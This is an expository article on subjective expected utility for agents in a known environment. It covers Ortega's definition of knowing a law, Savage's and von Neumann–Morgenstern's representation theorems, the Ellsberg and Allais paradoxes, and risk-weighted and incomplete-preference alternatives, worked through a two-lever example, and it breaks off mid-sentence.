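# Subjective expected utility and the choice of policy when the environment is known

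## What does it mean for an agent to know its environment?

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes a decision maker by probabilities for what may happen and a number, the utility, for how desirable each outcome would be. It recommends the option with the highest average utility. Leonard Savage gave axioms for the theory in 1954. Economists use it to analyse people's choices. Control engineers and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to design agents, meaning machines or programs that repeatedly act on their surroundings and receive information after each action.

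For an agent of this sort, the theory selects a policy, a rule that covers every situation the agent could encounter, and the designer must choose it before the agent acts. How well the choice turns out depends on the probabilities used to make it. The environment is known when those probabilities match how it actually behaves. In that case, the policy with the highest expected utility under those probabilities is in fact the best one, and finding it is a matter of calculation. A known environment is an idealisation, and it serves as the baseline for agents that have to learn which environment they are in.

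### Histories, policies and environment laws

An agent and its environment take turns for T steps, where T is called the horizon. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then the environment returns an observation oₜ. Actions and observations come from finite sets. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. We write hₜ for the history before the agent acts at step t, so h₁ is empty, and h for a complete history of T actions and T observations.

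This is the protocol in Ortega's (2010) Cambridge doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*. It is a simplification because it does not allow for variation in the timing of moves, which matters in tennis or with moving artillery. Ortega leaves open whether allowing for this would change the theory much.

A policy, written π, gives the probability π(aₜ ∣ hₜ) of each next action after each possible history. An environment law, written Q, gives the true probability Q(oₜ ∣ hₜ, aₜ) of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. This set-up is very general because both may depend on the entire past. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same set-up and treats the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present, observed state and the action, as a special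 case. Policies and environment laws are mathematically interchangeable, since swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out. In practice, the designer writes π but has to take Q as it is.

Suppose an agent pulls a lever twice, so T = 2. Each time it chooses a safe lever, S, or a risky lever, R, and observes the payoff, 1 or 0. The safe lever gives 1 with probability 0.55, and the risky lever gives 1 with probability θ, which for now is 0.8. Earlier pulls don't change these probabilities. One of the sixteen complete histories is R1 S0, in which the risky lever gives 1 and then the safe lever gives 0. A policy must specify a choice in five situations, the start and the four possible results of the first pull (S0, S1, R0, R1), even if it makes some of them impossible.

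Suppose the policy is to start with R, stay with it after a payoff, and switch to S after a miss. How likely is the history R0 S1? The agent pulls R with probability 1, the lever misses with probability 0.2, the agent switches with probability 1, and the safe lever pays with probability 0.55. The product is 0.11. Every history works this way, and because the order of multiplication does not matter, we can sort the factors into two groups:

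Pr(h) = π(h) × Q(h), where

π(h) = π(a₁ ∣ h₁) × π(a₂ ∣ h₂) × … (T factors)

Q(h) = Q(o₁ ∣ h₁, a₁) × Q(o₂ ∣ h₂, a₂) × … (T factors)

Q(h) is the probability that the environment returns the observations in h if it receives the actions in h, not the probability that h occurs. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use the same factorisation and note that it assumes the agent picks the action at each step before it sees that step's observation.

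The designer controls only π(h) in the formula. A policy that never pulls the risky lever rules out R0 S1, but no policy can change the 0.2 once the agent pulls the lever.

### The definition of a known environment

The designer gives the agent a policy and a model P, which consists of the probabilities P(oₜ ∣ hₜ, aₜ) with which the agent predicts the next observation. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) calls both subjective, in the sense that the designer chooses them unilaterally. Of the two, only the policy appears in the formula for Pr(h), so the model affects what happens only through the policy that the designer uses it to choose.

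Ortega defines knowledge as a match between model and law. An agent knows its environment if

P(oₜ ∣ hₜ, aₜ) = Q(oₜ ∣ hₜ, aₜ)

for every history up to the horizon, every action and every observation. The condition includes histories that will never occur. Imagine an agent that always pulls the safe lever and whose model gives 0.55 for that lever and 0.3 for the risky one. Its probabilities for everything it will ever see are correct. It still does not know its environment, because the risky lever would pay with probability 0.8. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, gloss the same definition by adding that the agent has to know the effects of given controls, that is, what each action would bring about. The demand is a reasonable one given what the model is for. To compare two policies a designer needs probabilities for the histories that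 each would produce, and the agent will go on to live through the histories of only one of them.

Murjani and Patel show how much the two standards can differ. They call two models globally equivalent if they give the same Q(h) for every history, and equivalent relative to a policy if they do so for every history that the policy can generate. Their example is a corridor with two actions, wait and run. Waiting produces "left" or "right" with equal probability under both models. In one model, the environment stores the first observation, and running reveals it again. In the other, it stores nothing, and running also produces "left" or "right" with equal probability. Given its actions, the history "wait, left, run, right" has probability 0 in the model with memory and 1/4 in the model without, but an agent that always waits never generates it. Murjani and Patel prove that under such a policy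 the odds between the two models never change, however much data there is, even though waiting takes the agent through both of the internal states that store the first observation.

They also give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. Under one theory, lateness persists into the next period, and under another it disappears. The planner's records fit both equally well because the rule prevents the only shipment that could distinguish the two theories. Good predictions along the path an agent actually takes are therefore weak evidence that it knows its environment in Ortega's sense.

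The definition requires extensive knowledge of counterfactuals, but an agent can meet it and still be ignorant of much else. An agent that knows the lever probabilities exactly still cannot tell whether the next pull will pay. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2*, list the field's simplifying assumptions as separate dimensions. One is whether the agent starts with its knowledge or has to learn it, and another is whether the effects of its actions are certain. Even if a delivery firm knows the accident rates and the location of every truck and parcel, a truck may still crash.

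An agent can know its environment without observing the full state of the world. A poker player who knew which cards are in the deck and exactly how the opponents play would have correct probabilities for every next event without seeing the opponents' cards, because these probabilities can be averaged over the hands the opponents might hold.

Ortega's definition concerns only the probabilities, so an agent can meet it and still be unable to compute a good policy. A chess player may know the rules, and even how the opponent chooses moves, but not know whether a given sacrifice wins. The answer follows from what the player knows, but finding it takes calculation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car, where stating the problem precisely is already a challenge.

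### When subjective and true expected utility coincide

A utility function U assigns a number U(h) to each complete history. Savage's axioms supply a justification for representing preferences this way. The expected utility of a policy is its average utility, with each history counted in proportion to its probability. Using the environment law gives the true expected utility:

EU(π) = sum over all complete histories h of π(h) × Q(h) × U(h)

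Using the model gives the subjective expected utility:

SEU(π) = sum over all complete histories h of π(h) × P(h) × U(h)

Here P(h) is the product of the model's T factors, built the same way as Q(h). The designer can compute SEU, while EU is the utility the agent will actually achieve on average.

Suppose now that the agent knows its environment. Each factor in P(h) then equals the matching factor in Q(h), so P(h) = Q(h) for every complete history. Replace Q(h) by P(h) in the formula for EU and it turns into the formula for SEU. Hence

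SEU(π) = EU(π) for every policy π.

Ortega derives the identity by the same substitution, which works for any policy and any utility function. Because the two scores are equal for every policy, they give the same ranking of policies, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. A designer can therefore choose a policy by computation alone, before the first action.

A less accurate model can easily satisfy the identity for one particular policy. Suppose utility is the number of payoffs, and the agent mistakenly gives the risky lever a 0.3 chance of paying off. If it always pulls the safe lever, its subjective and true expected utilities are both 1.1. But for the policy of pulling the risky lever twice, the subjective expected utility is 0.6 and the true one is 1.6. The two agree for all policies and all utility functions only if P(h) and Q(h) match on every complete history. To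 see why, suppose they differ on some history h*. Let the policy perform the actions of h* regardless of what it observes, and let the utility be 1 for h* and 0 for every other history. Then SEU is P(h*) and EU is Q(h*), so they differ.

Ortega's definition requires slightly more than this. If the risky lever always paid, the history R0 could not occur, yet the definition would still require the model to be right about the pull that follows it. The identity would still hold if the model were wrong there, because the probability of reaching that point is zero under both P and Q. The difference matters little in practice, but it shows that global equivalence, in Murjani and Patel's sense, is exactly the condition the identity needs.

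With θ = 0.8 known and utility equal to the number of payoffs, the two-lever problem is easy to solve by hand. The policy "risky lever twice" can produce four histories:

| History | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| R1 R1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 2 |
| R1 R0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1 |
| R0 R1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1 |
| R0 R0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

Pulling the risky lever twice yields 0.64 × 2 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.6 payoffs on average. No policy does better, because a risky pull adds 0.8 to the expected number of payoffs and a safe pull adds 0.55, whatever came before. Any policy is therefore worth 1.1 plus 0.25 times the average number of risky pulls it makes. A policy that starts with the risky lever and switches to the safe one after a miss makes 1.8 risky pulls on average, so it is worth 1.55. It loses 0.05 by reacting to a miss that carries no information. The best policy still leaves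 the agent with nothing 4% of the time, which does not indicate an error in the model.

### Optimal control and adaptive control

The distinction between known and unknown environments comes from control engineering. Ortega equates finding the best policy in a known environment with optimal control. The examples in the thesis are hitting a target with a cannon in known weather, solving a maze with a map, and running a robotic arm in a factory. If the weather cannot be measured, the maze has no map, or the robot is sent to explore Mars, the problem becomes one of adaptive control, in which the agent must learn how its environment behaves while acting in it.

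Engineers usually mean more than the law when they call a model known. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a known model includes the system equation, the probability distributions of the disturbances, the constraints on the controls and the cost function. The first two correspond to Q. The cost function corresponds to U, which Ortega's definition of knowing leaves out because the designer supplies it.

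*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the terms to the 1950s. In 1959 Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba arranged control processes in a series, from deterministic to stochastic to adaptive. They called a process adaptive only when the designer knows very little about the system's dynamics or even about the statistics of its random inputs. A known environment in Ortega's sense can be deterministic or stochastic, so randomness alone does not make a control problem adaptive.

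Hutter's agent for a known law, AIμ, has the same form as the agent described here. It acts in cycles, its policy depends on the history, and a distribution μ gives the probability of each next perception given the history and the latest action. AIμ is the policy with the highest expected utility under μ, where utility is the sum of the rewards received. Hutter presents AIμ as ordinary sequential decision theory in a new notation. He adds that the environment may really be random, or it may be deterministic, with μ expressing incomplete information about it. For AIμ, he takes μ to be the environment's true stochastic behaviour.

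An agent that doesn't know the law of its environment can use its own actions to learn about it. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea of dual control, which holds that a good control action in an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn how it works and be cautious enough to keep it stable. Too much of either interferes with the other. When θ is unknown in the two-lever problem, a first pull of the risky lever may yield a reward, and its result also helps the agent decide whether to pull that lever again. If the agent already knows that θ = 0.8, the pull may still yield a reward, but its result gives the agent no further information about θ.

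## How does subjective expected utility rank histories and policies?

Subjective expected utility theory ranks complete histories by their utility and policies by the average utility of the histories they produce. A designer could instead rank policies by their worst possible history, for instance, or by their chance of reaching some target, so the use of an average needs a reason. The usual reason is a representation theorem, which derives a utility function from conditions on preferences. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes such theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising subjective expected utility. The most famous, Savage's, also derives the probabilities. For an agent in a known environment, however, an older and simpler theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern fits better.

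### States, consequences and acts

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) introduces the theory with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The outcome depends on what the cook does with the sixth egg and on whether it is rotten.

| Act | Good egg | Rotten egg |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
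| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The columns are states, which describe whatever the chooser is uncertain about, and a set of states is an event. The entries are consequences, which include anything that could happen to the chooser and matter to them. Each row is an act, which assigns a consequence to every state. The table contains no probabilities or utilities. Savage starts with only the table and the chooser's preferences between acts.

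If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage adds more states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a spoiled omelet would force a further choice between toast and a restaurant, Savage splits the act into two plans, one for each response. A plan that covers every contingency therefore counts as a single act, chosen at the start. Savage calls this the "Look before you leap" principle and admits that nobody could follow it for a whole life, or even for a picnic or a game of chess. But a designer does choose a policy this way. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) also treats a sequence of decisions as a single choice of an action tree.

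### Savage's seven postulates

Savage numbers the conditions on preferences P1 to P7. Ortega's thesis lists the same conditions in a different order and calls Savage's P7 the "sure-thing principle". Most authors use that name for Savage's P2, and so does this account.

P1 requires a complete and transitive ranking. Completeness means that, of any two acts, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the standard "money pump" argument against cycles, in which the drinker swaps drinks around the cycle, pays a little for one of the swaps, and ends up with the original drink and less money. Savage defends transitivity more modestly, reporting that noticing such a cycle feels much like noticing a contradiction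 in one's beliefs, and that one of the three preferences is then easy to reverse.

P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. Suppose one ticket gives you coffee if it rains, another gives you tea if it rains, and both give you cake if it stays dry. If you prefer the coffee ticket, you should still prefer it when both tickets give you nothing on a dry day. Ranking acts by expected utility satisfies this principle because the shared consequences add the same amount to the expected utility of both acts.

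P3 requires that learning of an event not change the ranking of consequences, unless the chooser considers the event virtually impossible. Savage considers an apparent counterexample. Someone buying either a swimsuit or a tennis racket before a picnic prefers the swimsuit, but would change their mind on hearing that there is no water near the picnic site. Savage replies that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a swimsuit isn't a consequence in this sense. P3 is plausible only if the description of a consequence includes everything the chooser cares about. A complete history meets this condition as long as the designer cares about nothing outside it.

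P4 makes it possible to infer probabilities from bets. A person holding a brown egg and a white egg can win a dollar by naming one that turns out to be good. If they name the brown egg, Savage takes this to mean they consider it more likely to be good. P4 requires them to make the same choice when the prize is a penny. P5 requires only that the person prefers at least one consequence to another.

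P6 makes the probabilities numerical. It requires that if act h is better than act g, you can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that h remains better even if you change the consequence of g or h on any one of them to any other consequence. Savage motivates this with a coin tossed so many times that each particular sequence of heads and tails is too unlikely to affect the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes P5 and P6 as structural conditions that make measurement possible, not as demands of rationality. *Role of Subjective Probability Utility in Decision Making* anticipated some such compromise, because postulates strong enough to yield proper measures of probability and utility would hardly ever all be intuitively rational.

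P7 covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It requires that a chooser who doesn't prefer act f to any consequence that g might produce also doesn't prefer f to g, and the same holds with the preferences reversed. With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many complete histories, so P7 adds nothing to the other six postulates.

### The representation theorem

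Savage derives the probabilities first. One event counts as at least as probable as another if the chooser would be at least as willing to stake a prize on it. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, proves in detail that, given P1 to P5, this comparison behaves as a ranking by probability should. For example, if neither of two events overlaps with a third, adding the third to both doesn't change which is more probable. P6 then determines a numerical probability for every event, so an act with finitely many consequences is a lottery over those consequences. Savage obtains the utilities by adapting von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof.

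The result is as follows. Preferences satisfy P1 to P7 exactly when there are a probability P on events and a bounded, non-constant utility function U on consequences such that, for all acts f and g,

f is at least as good as g if and only if the average of U(f(s)) is at least the average of U(g(s)),

where P supplies the weights for the states s. The probability is unique. It is finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of two events that exclude each other add up, and it allows any event to be split in any proportion. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point: if U represents the preferences, so does aU + c for any positive a and any c, and no other function does.

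In the two-lever problem, a designer could multiply the number of payoffs by ten and add three. Pulling the risky lever twice would then score 19 instead of 1.6, and pulling the safe lever twice would score 14 instead of 1.1, but the ranking of policies would stay the same. Savage considered assuming that U is bounded but decided against this. Peter Fishburn and Savage later found that the postulates already imply that U is bounded.

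### Policies as acts

To apply subjective expected utility to agents, Ortega defines states, consequences and acts. A state is a response function, which specifies what the environment would return after every possible history and action. A deterministic policy and a response function together determine one complete history. Complete histories are therefore the consequences, and a policy is an act because it maps each response function to a history. If the environment is random, the chooser is uncertain which response function holds.

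With a single pull of a lever, there are four response functions:

| Act | Neither lever would pay | Only R would pay | Only S would pay | Both would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy "pull S" | S0 | S0 | S1 | S1 |
| Policy "pull R" | R0 | R1 | R0 | R1 |
| Constant act "R1" | R1 | R1 | R1 | R1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use their lifespan as the state, since quitting may lengthen it. They have to use something like their body's propensity to react to smoking. Using response functions as states avoids this problem because they are also propensities. They specify what would happen after each action, whichever one the agent takes.

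To predict the next observation, Ortega adds up the probabilities of all response functions that would return it after the given history and action. With more than one step, this works if the environment's responses at different points are independent. If they are not, the designer must first discard the response functions that conflict with the history and rescale the probabilities of the rest, or the agent would never learn anything from a payoff. When the law Q is known, the designer can avoid this problem by treating each response as a separate random draw with its probability under Q, and the response functions then reproduce Q exactly.

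The main difficulty is that Savage's theorem needs preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, and very few acts are policies. With four states and four histories, there are 4⁴ = 256 acts, of which only two are policies. Another 14 assign a possible history to each state but would require the agent to know the state in advance, as in "pull whichever lever is about to pay". The remaining 240 are contradictory because they assign some state a history that cannot occur in it. These include all four constant acts. For example, the constant act "R1" has the risky lever paying off even in states where it would not pay. With two pulls, there are 1,024 response functions and 16 histories, so the number of Savage acts has 1,234 digits. The 32 deterministic policies amount to only eight different acts, because a choice in a situation that the policy itself rules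 out does not affect the history.

Philosophers knew about nonsensical acts long before anyone applied the theory to response functions. John Broome called the requirement that every function count as an act the "rectangular field assumption". The assumption becomes less plausible as consequences become more detailed, and complete histories include the agent's every action and observation. There are ways to weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a similar result by Bradley that gives the set of prospects extra structure, and one by Gaifman and Liu that requires only two constant acts. Ortega's translation of the one-pull problem has fewer than two constant acts.

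P6 fails as well. Suppose the chooser thinks both levers might pay. Winning a prize in that state alone is then better than winning nothing in any state. P6 requires that the states can be divided into events so that adding the prize to the second act on any one event still leaves it worse than the first. But one of those events must contain the state in which both levers would pay, and adding the prize on that event makes the second act at least as good as the first. P6 therefore requires every single state to have probability zero, which is impossible with finitely many states. Ortega acknowledges that the axioms require infinitely many states and assumes that the designer already has P and U. Adding an endless series of coin tosses to the description of each state would satisfy P6, but the constant acts would still be contradictory.

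Savage's theorem therefore justifies the design rule only for a designer who is prepared to rank impossible acts. This matters for the claim that preferences reveal beliefs, because preferences between real policies are too few to reveal them. A designer who wants the agent to pull the risky lever may judge histories by their payoffs and think that θ exceeds 0.55, or may think that θ is 0.3 and like to see the risky lever pulled. Sunehag and Hutter similarly observe that an agent built for a single task can often manage with rough qualitative beliefs, and that its choices imply definite probabilities only if it can also choose coherently under every other reward scheme. Some philosophers, including James Dreier, think the need to rank impossible acts matters little.

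### A simpler theorem for a known law

When the designer knows the law Q, each policy π determines a lottery over complete histories, in which history h has probability π(h) × Q(h). The designer therefore does not need to derive probabilities from preferences. For example, with one pull and θ = 0.8, the policy "pull S" gives S1 with probability 0.55 and S0 with probability 0.45, while "pull R" gives R1 with probability 0.8 and R0 with probability 0.2.

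Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 concerns preferences over lotteries. For lotteries L and M and a number t between 0 and 1, let tL + (1 − t)M be the lottery that runs L with probability t and M otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
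- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then M is exactly as good as tL + (1 − t)N for some t from 0 to 1.
- Independence: for any N and any t above 0 and up to 1, L is at least as good as M if and only if tL + (1 − t)N is at least as good as tM + (1 − t)N.

Independence plays the same role here as the sure-thing principle does in Savage's theory. Continuity may look too strong when one outcome is terrible. Many people think no chance of gaining $10 could justify any risk of death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

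With finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some utility function U ranks all lotteries by their average utility. As in Savage's theorem, U is unique up to its scale and zero point.

To prove this, let b be the best history and w the worst, and suppose b is strictly better than w, since otherwise every lottery is equally good and a constant U will do. By independence, a lottery between b and w is better the higher its chance of b. By continuity, each history h is exactly as good as some lottery between b and w. Let U(h) be that lottery's chance of b. Take any lottery over histories and replace each h with its equivalent lottery between b and w. By independence, making these replacements one at a time doesn't change how good the whole lottery is. The result is a lottery between b and w whose chance of b is the sum, over all histories h, of the probability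 of h times U(h). This sum is the original lottery's average utility, so the lottery with the higher average utility is better.

The proof also gives a method for measuring utility. Suppose a designer cares only about the number of payoffs in two pulls, and considers one certain payoff exactly as good as an 80% chance of two payoffs and a 20% chance of none. The utilities of zero, one and two payoffs are then 0, 0.8 and 1. Pulling the risky lever twice has an expected utility of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896, so the designer considers it as good as an 89.6% chance of two payoffs. Pulling the safe lever twice has an expected utility of 0.6985.

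Utilities here apply to complete histories. In an example Savage discusses, someone might prefer a year of army rations to a year of caviar, yet welcome a 10% chance of caviar at each meal. These preferences are consistent because a lottery at each meal almost always leads to a year of mixed meals, which is a different outcome from a year of either food alone. Breaking the utility of a history into rewards for single steps requires further axioms.

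Like Savage's theorem, this one requires the designer to have preferences over options that aren't available. For example, no policy guarantees the history R1 when θ = 0.8. But a lottery that guarantees R1 involves no contradiction, since the policy "pull R" would produce it if θ were 1. In general, any probabilities for complete histories split, step by step, into probabilities for actions and probabilities for observations, so every lottery could be produced by some policy under some law. The designer therefore has to compare policies across possible environments, which is much easier to make sense of than a contradictory option, such as a lever that pays when it does not pay.

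Shafer (1986) argued in *Savage Revisited* that a subjective expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, which may or may not be convincing. In a known environment, the agent really is playing a game of chance, and the designer knows the odds.

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves the theorem, including both the existence and the uniqueness of U, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as entered, and Li's continuity axiom is too strong. Whenever L is at least as good as M, M is at least as good as N, and L is strictly better than N, it requires some mixture of L and N, with some chance of each, to be strictly better than M. But M could be L itself, and independence implies that mixing L with something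 worse never improves on L. As written, Li's axioms therefore hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. Restricting the continuity axiom to cases where L is strictly better than M and M is strictly better than N removes the problem.

### Describing choosers and advising designers

The axioms can serve as a prediction of what people do or as a standard for what they should do. Savage considered the predictive theory crude, though useful in limited domains, and mainly wanted the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency". Sunehag and Hutter likewise judge the theory insufficient as a description of human behaviour and better as a design principle for artificial intelligence. Evidence that people break the axioms therefore doesn't settle what a designer should do, but it becomes relevant if their choices still look right on reflection.

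Buchak's *Decision Theory* distinguishes two versions of the standard. The narrow version requires you to maximise the average of a given utility function. The wide version requires only that your preferences fit some utility function whose average you maximise. Only the wide version is equivalent to the axioms, but designers usually follow the narrow one, writing down a U and having the agent maximise its average. Suppose a designer finds one certain payoff as good as an 80% chance of two, but writes U as the number of payoffs because payoffs are easy to count. Offered one certain payoff or a 70% chance of two, the agent will compare 1 with 1.4 and gamble. The designer would prefer the certain payoff, which has a utility of 0.8 against 0.7 for the gamble, on a scale where getting nothing has utility 0 and two payoffs have utility 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports maximising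 the average of U only if U reflects how the designer would choose between lotteries.

Knowing that someone's preferences fit the axioms also doesn't tell us how they actually decide. Buchak cites an example by Lyle Zynda in which someone's beliefs break the laws of probability and their decision rule is not expected utility, but the two departures cancel out, so their preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a person's beliefs from their choices, but not for a designer who only wants the right policy.

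### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black. Many of the same people would rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires black to be more probable than red, because yellow wins under either option. Together, the preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Ortega calls this pattern the most notable evidence against subjective expected utility as a standard for decisions and adds that it puzzled even Savage.

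People find these choices attractive because both favoured bets have known odds, one in three and two in three, while the odds of the rejected bets are unknown. This reason disappears once people know how many black balls there are. With 20 black balls, red is the better bet in the first pair and "red or yellow" is the better bet in the second, by 70 balls to 60. With 40 black balls, both comparisons reverse, and with 30 the bets in each pair are equally good. Anyone who kept both of Ellsberg's preferences after learning the numbers would be turning down a better chance of the same prize or would have a strict preference between equal chances. Ellsberg's urn is therefore an objection to how Savage treats unknown probabilities, and it does not apply to a designer who knows the law.

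### Allais's gambles and risk-weighted utility

The French economist Maurice Allais found a problem that involves no unknown probabilities. Savage's version has two situations with two gambles each, and a draw from a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
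| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because a small risk of ending up with nothing seems too high a price for a chance at a larger fortune. Many of them also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in Gamble 4 is five times as large. If utility depends only on the prize, with prizes in millions, the first preference requires

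U(0.5) > 0.10 U(2.5) + 0.89 U(0.5) + 0.01 U(0), and hence 0.11 U(0.5) > 0.10 U(2.5) + 0.01 U(0).

The second requires

0.10 U(2.5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(0.5) + 0.89 U(0), and hence 0.10 U(2.5) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(0.5).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the values of U.

Savage at first had these preferences, but the table changed his mind. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble you choose within a situation, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and for those tickets the two situations are identical. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and considered his earlier choice an error. He compares it to the error of a man who adds a radio to a $2,134.56 car because the extra $93.85 looks trifling, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

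This reply will persuade people who already find the sure-thing principle compelling. Others can answer that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they make the $500,000 certain in the first situation. Savage accepts that someone who keeps both preferences after careful thought must abandon or modify the principle. Describing the outcomes more fully is another option, and it allows someone to keep both the preferences and the theory. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune may be worse than winning nothing when that was the likely result, and U can reflect this difference if the history includes the offers. But a sufficiently inventive description could make almost any choice consistent with the theory, and Savage warns that such strained reinterpretations risk making the theory a tautology.

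Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, set out in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, changes the decision rule instead. It begins with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are uncertain. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 2. The four gambles are then worth:

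- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

Gamble 1 ranks above Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3, which matches the preferences of Allais's subjects. In the survey cited above, Buchak notes that axioms weaker than those of expected utility are enough to yield a probability function and a utility function for a chooser who maximises something else. Satisfying these weaker axioms therefore doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility.

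Knowing the environment doesn't resolve this dispute, since Allais's gambles come with exact probabilities. Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. In the two-lever problem with θ = 0.8, pulling the risky lever twice gives a 96% chance of at least one payoff and a 64% chance of two, and no other policy improves either probability. A designer who counts payoffs will therefore choose it with any increasing r. But if the agent's options resemble Gambles 1 and 2, the designer has to decide how much a small risk of getting nothing should count. A traditional justification for expected utility is that when an agent faces the same gamble many times, its average result tends towards the expected value. Buchak reports that this justification has fallen out of favour and that arguments for the axioms have replaced it. It still has some weight for a designer who runs thousands of copies of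 an agent, whose outcomes are independent, and cares about the total, but little for a machine that acts once.

### Incomplete preferences

Someone who accepts every other axiom can still doubt completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Completeness is automatic if preferences are just dispositions to choose, because a chooser will always end up doing something, but if preferences are judgments about what is better, a person may have no judgment about some pairs of options. Savage considered allowing such gaps. He guessed that this would lose much of the theory's power for little gain in realism, but he left the question open.

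In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, without completeness, preferences that satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms can still be represented, but by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One lottery is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility.

Suppose each pull of the risky lever also causes some wear, and the designer can say only that the damage is equivalent to losing between 0.1 and 0.4 of a payoff. If the loss is 0.1 per pull, pulling the risky lever twice is worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is more than the 1.1 from pulling the safe lever twice. If the loss is 0.4 per pull, pulling the risky lever twice is worth only 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is less than 1.1. The designer therefore cannot rank the two policies, despite knowing the environment exactly.

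Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other axioms. Here any cost in the range meets this requirement. Below 0.25 the agent should pull the risky lever twice, above 0.25 it should pull the safe lever twice, and at exactly 0.25 all policies are equally good. The agent will still pull one lever or the other if the designer doesn't specify the cost, but the program's default will then determine which.

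## When can a utility over whole histories be written as rewards?

Ten pulls of the levers can produce 4¹⁰ complete histories, just over a million, and a utility function can give each one its own number. Designers rarely specify a utility this way. They usually give the agent a reward at each step and have it maximise the sum, often giving later rewards less weight. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), conjectured that whatever we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this reward hypothesis is right depends on which utilities over histories a sum of rewards can reproduce.

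### Every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility

A utility over complete histories is so flexible that its mere existence rules out very little behaviour. Take any deterministic policy π and define

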